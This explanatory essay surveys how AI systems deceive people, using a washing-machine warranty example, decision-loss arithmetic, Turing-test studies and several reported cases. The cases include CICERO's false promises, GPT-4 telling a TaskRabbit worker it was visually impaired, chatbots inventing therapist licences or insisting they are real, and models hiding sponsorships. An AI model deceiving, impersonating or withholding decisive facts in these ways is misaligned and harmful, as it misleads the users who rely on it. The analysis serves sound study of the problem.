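# Five ways an AI system can deceive people: imitating, obfuscating, tricking, calculating and reframing

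## What counts as deception by an AI system?

An AI system deceives a person when it pursues some aim other than the truth by causing that person to believe something false. The system may be a chatbot built on a language model (an AI system trained on text to produce text), a voice assistant, a shopping site's recommendation engine, or an AI agent, which takes actions such as sending messages and making purchases. The aim may be a sale, a longer conversation, a vote or a win in a game. The computer scientists, philosophers, media scholars and lawyers who write about such cases do not share a definition. This matters because a law against "deceptive techniques" applies only to what courts and regulators agree to call deceptive.

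Computer scientists expected the problem well before today's chatbots existed. In *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, Castelfranchi predicted "purposively deceiving computers". Some would work for malicious owners, while others would deceive for good reasons, as when an information system misinforms an unauthorised user to protect confidential data. *Characterising Deception in AI* (2021), a survey by Masters, Smith, Sonenberg and Kirley, sorted the research into five categories: imitating, obfuscating, tricking, calculating and reframing.

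The survey draws on many branches of AI, and some of that work is not about deceiving users. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), which Masters co-wrote, is about agents that plan so as to hide their purposes from an observer. The definitions below apply the five labels specifically to the deception of people who use AI systems, so they differ from the survey's own wording, which has to fit a wider range of research.

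### Five ways to mislead one customer

A hypothetical purchase can illustrate all five kinds of deception. A household is buying a washing machine from an online shop, and the shop's chatbot offers an extended warranty.

An AI system imitates when it falsely appears to be a person, an authority or a being with feelings. For example, a chatbot may have a photograph and the name Anna, and pause before each answer as if typing, so that a customer thinks someone with experience of broken washing machines is giving advice. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that makes phone calls, booking a hair salon appointment in a synthetic voice with pauses and hesitations. The employee who answered seemed to take it for a human caller, although some commentators suspected that Google had doctored the recording (Natale, *Deceitful Media*, 2021).

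Obfuscating means hiding, omitting or blurring a fact that the decision depends on. The chatbot describes the warranty at length but leaves out that the manufacturer's guarantee already covers the first two years. Tricking means giving false signals about the situation to get a person to take a particular step. For example, a banner says that the offer ends in four minutes, when the shop will make the same offer tomorrow.

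Calculating means deceiving because the deception scores better on the system's objective. Suppose the shop has trained its chatbot to sell as many warranties as possible. Answers that exaggerate the risk of a breakdown sell more warranties, so training makes those answers more frequent, even if no employee ever wrote a false figure. Calculating describes why a system deceives more than how, so it can overlap with the other categories. For example, a false signal can count as both tricking and calculating.

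Reframing means presenting facts, often true ones, so that the person draws a false conclusion. For example, an AI system might accurately tell a customer that a warranty costs 120 euros and a single repair costs 600. The customer may conclude that the warranty is good value, which is false if the machine almost never breaks down.

### How the list reached the EU AI Act

*Regulating AI*, a paper by Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann of the University of Bath for the 2024 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, brought the five categories into the debate on European law. It examined Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which was still a draft. The European Parliament had added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the practices the article would ban, but had defined neither term. Zhong and colleagues proposed definitions of both.

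The list takes up one sentence of their paper. They cited the categories as "deception techniques" from earlier reviews, noted that there was already plenty of research on deception, and gave worked examples of subliminal and manipulative techniques instead. A research classification became a list of things that a ban might cover, with no test for any of the five. The list doesn't help a regulator decide how much a chatbot has to leave out before an omission counts as obfuscating.

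Zhong and colleagues based their definitions of deception and manipulation on Cohen's 2018 distinction between the content of a judgement and its form. A person who makes a decision takes in information and then weighs it. Deception corrupts the information that goes into the weighing, "feeding it the wrong data" in Cohen's phrase, so the person weighs as usual but reaches a bad result. Manipulation interferes with the weighing. Zhong and colleagues defined deception as producing false information to distort the content of a decision, and manipulation as distorting the form or structure of the judgement process. Both definitions add that the outcome may not be in the decision maker's best interests.

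Read literally, this definition of deception is narrower than the list of techniques it accompanies. It would exclude obfuscating by omission and reframing with true facts, since the chatbot that doesn't mention the manufacturer's guarantee and the chatbot that correctly compares 120 euros with 600 produce no false information. Cohen's own formulation covers these cases better, because omissions and slanted selections can supply the wrong data to a judgement, as falsehoods do. The five categories require this wider reading.

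Other researchers draw the line between deception and manipulation differently. El-Sayed and Brown (2024), in a Google paper on persuasion by generative AI, distinguished rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. Under their definition, a false breakdown rate is a form of manipulation. A finding that a chatbot "manipulates" its users can therefore mean that it pressured them, misinformed them, or both, depending on which definition the researchers used. Cohen's distinction has the advantage of separating these two problems, which have different remedies.

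### Whether deception needs an intention

The harder dispute is about intent. Suppose the true risk of a breakdown during the warranty is 5%, but the shop's chatbot tells a customer it is 30%. An employee may have typed the false figure into the chatbot's instructions. Training the chatbot to make sales may have favoured high figures without anyone noticing. Or the chatbot may have garbled a number from a test report, once, to no one's advantage. The customer's belief is equally false in all three cases, but few people would call the garbled number a deception.

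Traditional definitions sort these cases by what the deceiver meant to do. Heather Roff, a security researcher, reviewed two such definitions in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*. The strategist Barton Whaley required an intent to manipulate another party. The psychologists Bond and Robinson required that false communication benefit the communicator. Roff pointed out that this may exclude altruistic deception, such as a robot butler saying "Very nice" when its owner asks how he looks. In her account, intent requires a theory of mind, which means the agent must understand itself and be able to reason about what others want, believe and are likely to do. If deception requires such intent, then either today's systems do not deceive, or the deceiver is always a person using the system as a tool.

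Zhan, Xu and colleagues set out a strict version of the intentional view in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025). They define a deceiver as someone who intentionally makes the target believe something the deceiver believes to be false, with an ulterior goal. They argue that chatbots such as ChatGPT cannot do this because these systems have no model of the user's mind and no grasp of the consequences of their answers. By this definition, the employee who typed in the 30% is the only deceiver.

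*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal for the wording of the ban, also required intention but attributed it to the machine. It defines deception as an AI system intentionally misleading people about itself (its goals, abilities, workings or effects) in order to distort a user's understanding, preferences or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It is odd for a rule meant to protect consumers to cover only false impressions about the system itself. A chatbot that lies about a product, such as a washing machine, would apparently not be covered, although one that passes itself off as Anna would be.

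In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) defined deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" for the sake of some result other than truth. To count as deception, a system's behaviour must form a regular pattern, the pattern must tend to create false beliefs in users, and it must arise because the system was optimised for something other than accuracy, such as winning or pleasing the user. The definition does not require the system to literally have beliefs and goals. For reducing risk, they argued, it is enough that people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

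Their best-known example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and tried to train to be honest. Game transcripts show that CICERO, playing as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England there, then told Germany that the attack could begin. This wasn't a change of mind, because CICERO had already agreed to the invasion when it made the promise to England. An observer can establish this from the transcript, without a theory of what goes on inside CICERO.

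Under the three conditions, the sales-trained chatbot in the washing machine example deceives. The chatbot that garbled a number does not, since Park and colleagues treat plain confabulation as a separate source of false information. They also set apart deepfakes and other material that people produce with AI to mislead, because the systematic manipulation is not the AI's own. The employee who types in a false figure is left out too, although the customer loses just as much, because Park and colleagues are concerned with deception that a system has learned.

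The boundary between error and deception is also less firm than the definition suggests. Park and colleagues count it as deceptive when language models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because developers train the models to imitate human text that contains the mistake. The same training can also produce confabulated facts. The two differ mostly in how regularly they occur, which a customer who sees only one answer cannot observe.

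Daniel Chavez Heras, a lecturer in digital culture at King's College London, criticised the definition in a comment for the Science Media Centre, which collects expert reactions for journalists. He noted that Park and colleagues admit it is unclear whether AI systems have beliefs and desires, then treat them as if they did by choosing a definition that needs no "moral subject outside the system". This is a strong objection where responsibility is concerned, because calling the chatbot the deceiver can make the shop that trained it for sales look uninvolved. It is a weaker objection to using the behavioural definition to find cases, because an investigator can identify the pattern first and then ask who set the objective.

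Two 2026 papers move towards that division of labour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts the behavioural definition as a baseline because deceptive behaviour can do harm without any deceptive mechanism inside the system, as when poker-playing computers harmed gamblers long ago. It adds that when a person uses a model to mislead others, the deceptive objective belongs to that person unless the model itself selects the misleading behaviour for its expected effect. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) treats goal-directedness as a separate dimension of its classification. When a model leaves its uncertainty out of an answer, the omission can be a habit or a strategy to protect a goal. Only a few kinds of deception, such as false promises, inherently require a goal.

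Researchers have yet to agree on a definition. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey by a large project team, borrowed from the study of animal signals and described AI deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system itself. This brought back a condition close to Bond and Robinson's, that the deceiver must benefit. The condition is hard to apply to a commercial chatbot, because the shop, not the chatbot, benefits from a sale.

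Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word for different purposes. Researchers who want to know whether a model schemes need to establish what happens inside it. A customer who has bought a useless warranty cares more about where the false belief came from and who profits from it. The broad definition at the head of this section suits the customer's case. Like the definition used by Park and colleagues, it requires an aim other than the truth and doesn't require the machine to have a mind. It differs from theirs in letting the aim belong to anyone, whether that is the employee who wrote the instructions, the company that chose the training objective, or the system itself, in whatever sense a system has aims. The garbled number doesn't count as deception under this definition because it served no aim.

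### Banal deception

Natale separated deception from intent more fully than Park and colleagues did. His term "banal deception" covers everyday situations in which a technology draws on features of human perception and psychology, especially the tendency to attribute agency to things and personality to voices. For example, a voice assistant's name, gendered voice and polite phrases lead people to imagine a personality and even wish it goodnight, although they know it does not sleep.

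Unlike fraud, banal deception is so ordinary that users hardly notice it and do not think of it as deception. It also has some value to them, because an assistant with a human manner is easier to live with. A voice or a line of text conveys so little that users have room to imagine a character behind it. In Natale's account, users draw on their own capacity for illusion, much as a cinema audience does, and are not dupes.

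He anticipated the complaint that this makes deception the same as normal perception. He answered that deception forms a spectrum, from barely noticeable effects to fraud and outright lies, and that research on the mild end helps explain the severe end. In his view, the outcome determines whether a given case is acceptable. A companion chatbot that awakens affection may be harmless until the company behind it uses that affection to influence users' political opinions.

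The concept helps detect a risk early but is poorly suited to drawing a legal boundary. Someone who says goodnight to a voice assistant knowing that it is software holds no false belief, so nobody has deceived them in the sense used for the five categories. Someone who comes to believe that a companion chatbot misses them does hold a false belief, and if the company designed the chatbot to produce that belief because it keeps people subscribed, the case fully counts as imitating. The same design can deceive one user but not another, or deceive the same user in some months but not others.

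Zhan and colleagues used the term broadly, to cover false, inaccurate or misleading answers from ChatGPT, and asked 220 users which kinds they had encountered. Over-simplified answers were the most common, reported by 53.64% of users, followed by outdated information at 42.27%. In interviews with 12 of the participants, people described becoming more cautious after such experiences, though some came to trust ChatGPT more once they saw its advantages. The percentages cannot serve as rates of deception, because the researchers supplied the categories and outdated answers are usually errors with no aim behind them. A survey like this also misses every successful deception, since users who still hold the false belief don't know they have anything to report.

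### Decision loss

A definition is used to decide whether deception has occurred, but the harm it did has to be measured separately. For choices between options with known payoffs, a simple measure is decision loss, which is the expected value of the user's best option minus the expected value of the option they were led to choose, both calculated from the true facts. An option's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

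Take the warranty again, with invented figures throughout. It costs 120 euros and covers one repair at 600 euros. If *p* is the probability of a breakdown during the period of cover, then buying the warranty, compared with going without, is worth on average

600 × *p* − 120 euros.

At the true risk of 5%, the cover is worth 30 euros and costs 120, so the buyer loses 90 euros on average. The best option is to decline, which has a value of zero. A customer who believes the chatbot's figure of 30% values the cover at 180 euros, expects to gain 60, and buys it. The decision loss is 0 − (−90), or 90 euros. The calculation leaves out the expected gain of 60 euros because that gain is based on the customer's mistaken belief about the risk.

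The formula also shows that a false belief does financial damage only if it changes the person's choice. Buying breaks even at a risk of 20%, since 120 divided by 600 is 0.2. A chatbot that gave the risk as 15% would have tripled the true figure but done no financial damage, because a customer who reasons by expected value would still decline. A chatbot that gave it as 21% would cause the whole loss of 90 euros, as much as one that gave 30%. Understating the risk can also do damage. If the true risk were 30% and the chatbot gave it as 5%, the customer would decline a good offer and forgo 60 euros.

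The other techniques affect different parts of the same calculation. If the system doesn't mention the manufacturer's guarantee, the customer overvalues the cover, because the guarantee already protects part of the 600 euros. Anna's name and photograph don't change the figures but make the customer more willing to believe them. The comparison of 120 euros with 600 is true but omits *p*, so the customer has to guess it.

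Decision loss has limits as a measure of harm. A household that could not find 600 euros at short notice may reasonably pay 120 euros for security even at a 5% risk, so the calculation should reflect what money is worth to that household, not only the number of euros. An honest mistake about the risk produces the same 90-euro loss as a lie, so the measure doesn't distinguish deception from error. A lonely person who believes that a chatbot loves them may also be thoroughly deceived but have no decision loss, because they buy nothing and choose nothing as a result.

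The measure makes the contrast with manipulation precise. Suppose a second customer knows that the true risk is 5%. The shop really does withdraw the offer after two minutes, and the chatbot sends a stream of reminders while the clock runs. With fifteen quiet minutes, this customer would work out that the cover is worth only 30 euros and not the 120 it costs, but under pressure they buy it. The decision loss is again 90 euros, but every belief behind the decision was true, and the customer weighed them badly. Learning the true breakdown rate would prevent the first customer's loss but not the second's, because the second already knows the rate and needs more time. If the two-minute deadline were false, the second customer would also hold a false belief, and the shop would have both deceived and manipulated them.

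## How can an AI system deceive by imitating a person?

A shop's chatbot that calls itself Anna can lead a customer to believe falsely that it is human, is someone they know, is a qualified engineer, or cares about them. These beliefs affect different decisions, and a customer can hold one without the others. For example, a customer who knows that Anna is software may still follow its advice because it claims to have an engineer's certificate.

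### Passing for a human

An AI system that passes for a human, but no one in particular, makes people believe only that they are communicating with a person. That belief affects how much time and courtesy they give, how much they cooperate, and whether they treat an experience the system describes as something that happened to someone.

Researchers measure this kind of imitation with the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. In the standard form, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine. Both try to seem human, and the interrogator picks the one they think is the person. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than guessing. The test directly measures whether a machine can make people believe it is human, though philosophers still dispute what passing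 implies about intelligence.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran an early version online. GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best set of instructions, while real people convinced their interrogators in only 66%. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used the harder format, in which the interrogator compares a person and a machine side by side. In that study, 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. New participants later played 396 games of fifteen minutes each. Some models received only background facts about the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who uses internet slang.

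| Machine witness | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

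A score above 50% means that interrogators chose the machine over a real person more often than not. This is possible because they compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can match their idea of a person better than a human does. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

The gap between 73% and 36% for the same model suggested that a model needed a person to write its instructions before it could imitate people convincingly. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested whether ChatGPT 5.2 could write its own. They gave it the description of the experiment that human participants received, asked it to draft instructions for a convincing imitator, and added only a limit on the length of its answers. The games were in Finnish and had no time limit. Segersven and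 Henttonen expected the model to fail, because Finnish text is relatively scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language.

Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen summarised this as an identification ratio, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total:

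(17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03.

Perfect identification would give a score of 1 and guessing would give 0. The estimate is rough because there were so few judges: the spread of their answers implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.36, and at the top of that range judges would be right about two times in three. The study therefore shows that a model can write itself a workable disguise, but doesn't prove that Finns cannot tell the difference.

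Neither team found a cue that ordinary users could depend on to spot the machine. In the Finnish games, judges who relied on slang, typos and grammar were wrong more often than right. Judges who looked for personal memories, tastes and emotions did slightly better than chance, but questions about human experiences were among the least effective in the American games. The American interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, which few people would do to a stranger they believed to be human. People who knew more about language models were better at spotting the machine in the 2023 test, but this knowledge had no consistent effect in the later ones.

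These experiments measure how well models can pass as human when told to, not how often commercial chatbots try. Jones and Bergen point out that a model without such instructions might fail simply by admitting that it is an AI. In other respects, the test is harder for the model than ordinary life, because the interrogators know that one of the two witnesses is an AI and are trying to identify it. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into mixed group discussions where everyone judged everyone else, and participants still sometimes mistook models for people.

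### Three cases of passing for human

When Google's Duplex program called a salon to book a hair appointment in the 2018 demonstration, the employee only had to decide whether to stay on the line and offer a time. A salon that gains a real customer this way loses nothing from that decision. Critics still objected that Duplex gave her no chance to decide whether to talk to a machine. Google said within days that Duplex would identify itself on calls.

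OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 posed as a person. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested the model before its release, had it hire a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. Websites use these puzzles to keep bots out. The worker asked whether the client was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then replied that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. The worker solved the puzzle.

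The worker's question suggests that GPT-4's answer affected the decision to help. The lie also gave the worker a reason to help, since a blind person, unlike a bot, has a legitimate need to get past a CAPTCHA. The case is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could act alone, because the testers guided it and carried out steps for it. But nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that anyone suggested the excuse.

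Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to imitate people on r/changemyview, a Reddit community whose members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a language model had written them, which broke the community's rules. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after protests the researchers decided not to publish their results. In their draft, they had reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

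Readers can assess an argument without knowing who wrote it, but they can't assess testimony that way. A survivor's account of how the police treated her is evidence only if she exists and the events happened. The comments that invented such accounts therefore damaged readers' judgement more than the mere pretence that a human was writing. The persuasion figures don't show how much the disguise contributed, because no group in the experiment saw the same comments labelled as AI-written.

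### What changes when a bot discloses what it is

An earlier experiment did separate what people were told about their partner from how the partner behaved. For *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had almost 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma online. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each can gain by betraying, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Some participants played against a person and others against a bot, and the researchers misled some of them about which it was.

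In a repeated game, bots that posed as humans persuaded their partners to cooperate more often than real humans did. This advantage disappeared when bots disclosed that they were bots. Participants kept distrusting them even after many rounds of cooperative play.

This result complicates the idea that deception harms the person deceived. Steady cooperation benefits both players, so participants who wrongly thought their partner was human probably made better choices than those who knew the truth. Disclosure would therefore do worse here on decision loss, the measure introduced for the washing machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* suggested that help desks run by bots might assist people faster if the bots could pass as human.

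The conclusion depends on the bot being built to cooperate. A bot built to exploit its partners would benefit from the same false belief, and a player has no way to know which kind they are facing. The Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped for a default "right to know", at least where an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. That limit makes sense because not knowing may matter little to someone tracking a parcel but a lot to someone deciding whom to trust with money or secrets.

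Language models have not removed this distrust. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reported that trust fell when people knew that conversational AI was acting on behalf of another person in a game. Fabian Dvorak of the University of Konstanz led the research. A company whose bot needs people's cooperation therefore has a commercial reason not to disclose that it is a bot, and disclosure laws address this problem.

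### Impersonating a particular person

An AI system that impersonates a particular person exploits an existing relationship by making the listener believe that the caller is their daughter, employer or president. People decide whether to pay, share a password or follow an instruction based on who they think is asking. Someone who would never send money to a stranger may send it within minutes to a caller they believe is their grandchild.

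In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primaries, a recorded message in President Biden's voice told Democratic voters not to vote. An estimated tens of thousands of people received it. The voice was a clone, synthetic speech modelled on recordings of a real person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the political consultant behind the call was fined $6 million and later faced criminal charges, and that the company that transmitted it was fined $1 million. Anyone who stayed at home because of the message lost their vote, a harm that is hard to express in money.

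Barrington and her colleagues tested whether listeners can tell cloned voices from real ones, using clones of 220 speakers. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some of the voices were artificial. When both clips came from the same real person, the median listener said "same" for every pair. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that person, the median listener said "same" for 83% of pairs. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was only 11%, so participants weren't just answering "same" to everything.

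Another 300 people heard single clips and had to say whether each was real or AI-generated. Although they knew that clones were present, they correctly identified only 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These figures may not carry over directly to a call that imitates a relative. The clips averaged about five seconds, and people detected AI voices more accurately in longer ones. The listeners also didn't know the speakers. According to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, people have robust mental representations of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that fools strangers may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well. However, a frightened parent on a poor phone line is in a worse position to detect a clone than a volunteer in a quiet room, and the experiments did not test those conditions.

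Written impersonation is developing too. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that developers have moved from giving language models general personas to building models that imitate particular people.

### How much a familiar voice is worth as evidence

People treat a familiar voice as proof of identity because, until recently, almost nobody else could produce it. An example with invented figures shows what happens to that proof when cloning becomes easy. Suppose that one in five urgent calls asking a family for money is genuine, and that the family recognises a genuine relative's voice 95% of the time. Let *f* be the share of impostors whose voice the family also accepts. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a call is genuine once the voice seems to match:

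(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × *f*).

Before anyone listens to the voice, the probability that the caller is a real relative is 20%. If impostors have to use their own voices and pass 1% of the time, a match raises that probability to 0.19 / 0.198, or 96%. If they use clones and pass 80% of the time, a match raises it only to 0.19 / 0.83, or 23%, even though the family recognises its real relatives as well as before.

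The difference can reverse the right decision. Suppose the caller asks for 1,000 euros, and sending it to a relative in real trouble would spare the family 3,000 euros of harm. Compared with refusing, sending the money is then worth, on average, 3,000 euros times the probability that the call is genuine, minus 1,000 euros, so it makes sense only if that probability is above one third. A family that still relies on the old figure of 96% expects to gain about 1,879 euros and pays. At the true figure of 23%, it loses about 313 euros on average.

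The family holds a false belief about who is calling and an outdated belief about how reliable voices are. Correcting only the outdated belief creates another problem, because a family that refuses every caller will also refuse the one in five who needs help. Ringing the relative back on a number the family already has is better than trusting the voice or refusing every caller, because it provides evidence that a voice clone doesn't affect.

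### Recorded losses to voice-clone fraud

Official figures for voice-clone fraud are much smaller than the totals often cited for it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted AI-related fraud separately in its report on 2025, which listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). AARP, an American organisation for older people, put older adults' share of the losses at $352 million. These totals cover every kind of fraud with a reported AI element, including false profiles, forged documents and fabricated videos.

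Victims reported losing more than $5 million to "distress scams", in which a caller imitates a family member in an emergency, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is less than 1% of the $893 million, and it is the closest figure to a total for scams that clone a relative's voice. Businesses lost more than $30 million to payment frauds that used AI-generated e-mails or cloned voices, but that figure combines the two.

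Both sums are small compared with wider fraud losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) put total losses from business e-mail compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, at about $3.05 billion. Only around 1% of that had a recorded AI element. AI may still be rare in these crimes, or victims may not know that it played a part. A parent who never learns that the voice was synthetic will report an ordinary scam or nothing at all. Some victims don't notice even the fraud itself. The same report found that 78% of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom the FBI warned in 2025 had not realised they were being defrauded. The $5 million is therefore better treated as a minimum than as an estimate.

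### Claiming a role or licence

A chatbot that claims to be a doctor or therapist leads people to think a trained and accountable professional is advising them. That belief affects whether they follow the advice, how much they confide, and whether they seek treatment elsewhere.

A professional licence shows that a therapist has passed an examination. In most systems, it also means that the therapist has a duty of confidentiality and that a regulator can hear complaints. A chatbot posing as a licensed therapist could deceive its user about both of these protections, even if it gave exactly the advice that a good therapist would. For example, the user might describe a crime, an affair or a suicidal thought because they wrongly believe that the law protects the conversation.

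In early 2025 the American Psychological Association warned the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about chatbots that present themselves as therapists. It cited lawsuits over two teenagers who had used "psychologist" characters on Character.AI, a platform where users create and talk to chatbot characters. One died by suicide and the other became violent towards his parents. The lawsuits did not establish that the false title caused either outcome, since both teenagers also used the platform in other ways.

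Samantha Cole of 404 Media tested the claim of a licence more directly in *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* (2025). Chatbots that users had built with Meta's tools told her they were licensed and, when asked, gave her invented licence numbers and qualifications. A chatbot can produce such numbers without anyone having entered them, because a language model playing a therapist tends to answer as a therapist would, including when asked for credentials.

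Platforms can reply that these characters are fictional, and Character.AI displays notices saying so. This defence works for a user who invents a therapist character for a story, but it is much weaker when someone in distress picks "therapist" from a menu, asks whether it is qualified, and gets a licence number. That person is checking a fact rather than continuing a story, and a general notice at the edge of the screen does little to counter a specific false answer. Cole's tests and the lawsuits establish that chatbots make such claims, but not how many users believe them or give up real treatment as a result.

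### Displaying feelings

Companion chatbots send users messages such as "I missed you," "I worry about you" or "I love you." A user who takes these messages literally believes that the chatbot has feelings toward them, and may therefore renew a subscription, spend an evening talking to it, turn down other company or hesitate to leave. This is why chatbots that discourage goodbyes can succeed in keeping users in the conversation.

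It is harder to tell whether the belief is false than in the other cases, because no accepted test can establish whether an AI system feels anything. But many emotional statements contain claims that engineers can check. "I thought about you all afternoon" implies that the chatbot was active between conversations. A typical chatbot computes only when it has a message to process, so the sentence is false whether or not the chatbot is conscious. "I enjoy talking to you" contains no such claim. A company that has its chatbot say this can't be sure the sentence is false, but it also has no good grounds to assert that it is true.

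Philosophers argued about machines designed to seem warm before language models made them common. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), Robert Sparrow objected to robot pets for lonely older people. He argued that owners benefit significantly only if they delude themselves about what the relationship is, and that giving them the pets encourages the delusion. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), John Danaher argued instead that if a robot consistently behaves as though it has an emotion, displaying that emotion is not deceptive, because behaviour is also our evidence for other people's feelings. In his account, the serious wrong is to use the display to hide something else, as when a friendly robot secretly records its owner.

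Danaher's standard is harder for companion chatbots to meet than it first appears. People judge affection by what someone does over time as well as by what they say. A friend who cares will put up with inconvenience, tell unwelcome truths and remain the same person from month to month. A chatbot's words can be consistent, but its conduct depends on the decisions of the company that runs it. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and users described partners who had turned cold overnight. Their grief suggests that they had relied on their partners staying the same, as the product's language implied they would, although the company had never promised this.

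An AI system can be warm without deceiving anyone. A patient tone makes instructions easier to follow, and a customer can enjoy Anna's good manners without believing anything about her inner life. Whether a design is deceptive therefore depends on what users come to believe, not just on its use of names, photographs or typing pauses. A company could find out what users believe by asking them.

### When users know they are talking to a machine

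A common objection to treating imitation as deception is that people know what chatbots are. Someone who opens a companion app, for example, has chosen to talk to software. The objection is a good one in many cases, including most of the everyday illusions that Natale called banal deception.

The objection doesn't apply to the TaskRabbit worker, the members of r/changemyview or the voters in New Hampshire, none of whom chose to deal with a machine. It also addresses only one of the beliefs that imitation can create. A user may know that a therapist character is software and still think a clinician supervises it, or know that a companion is software and still think it would suffer if they left.

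People who know they are talking to an AI can also come to believe it is a person. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in August 2025 on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mental abilities had declined after a stroke. He had been exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot created by Meta. It flirted with him, repeatedly assured him that it was real, and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. He fell on his way there in March 2025 and died of his injuries. The conversation opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen.

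Wongbandue's case shows why a single notice at the start of a conversation is a weak safeguard. He raised doubts during the conversation, while he could still decide not to travel, and the chatbot gave him false answers. Because he was unusually vulnerable, his case can't show how ordinary users respond.

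## How can an AI system obscure what a user needs to know?

An AI system obfuscates when it hides, omits or blurs a fact that the user's decision depends on. It can mislead the user this way without saying anything false, whereas a chatbot that invents a licence number makes a false statement that someone could check.

Suppose someone wants to borrow 10,000 euros and repay it in one sum after a year. Lender A charges 6% interest plus a 500-euro fee. Lender B charges 8% and no fee. The loans cost

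A: 10,000 × 0.06 + 500 = 1,100 euros,

B: 10,000 × 0.08 = 800 euros.

An assistant on a comparison site tells the borrower that A charges 6% and B charges 8%. Both statements are true. The borrower calculates that A costs 600 euros, 200 euros less than B, and takes it. In fact A costs 300 euros more than B, which is the borrower's decision loss.

The assistant could cause the same mistake in other ways. It could mention the fee in the ninth paragraph of a long answer about credit scores and early repayment. It could say that "some charges may apply" when it has the exact figure. Or it could recommend A without revealing that A pays the site a commission. The commission doesn't change the sums, but knowing about it would give the borrower a reason to check them. None of these answers contains a false sentence, and a borrower who doesn't know that loans can carry fees won't think to ask about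 one.

### Leaving out a decisive fact

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models leave out when the company running them has something to sell. Models from seven families acted as booking assistants for a flight site, with instructions that encouraged but didn't require them to favour certain sponsoring airlines. In one experiment, a simulated user asked to book with a non-sponsoring airline, while the model also had information about a much more expensive sponsored flight.

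Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the cost, duration or stopovers of either flight. But when the models brought up the sponsored flight, they concealed the price in 21% of cases on average and the sponsorship in 65%. Mostly weaker models concealed the price. GPT-3.5 did so in 92% of cases, while Claude 4.5 Opus never did. Stronger models were not reliably better at disclosing the sponsorship, which GPT-5.1 concealed in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. The experiment measured what models leave out, as judged by another language model. It had no human users, so it doesn't show what people conclude from the replies.

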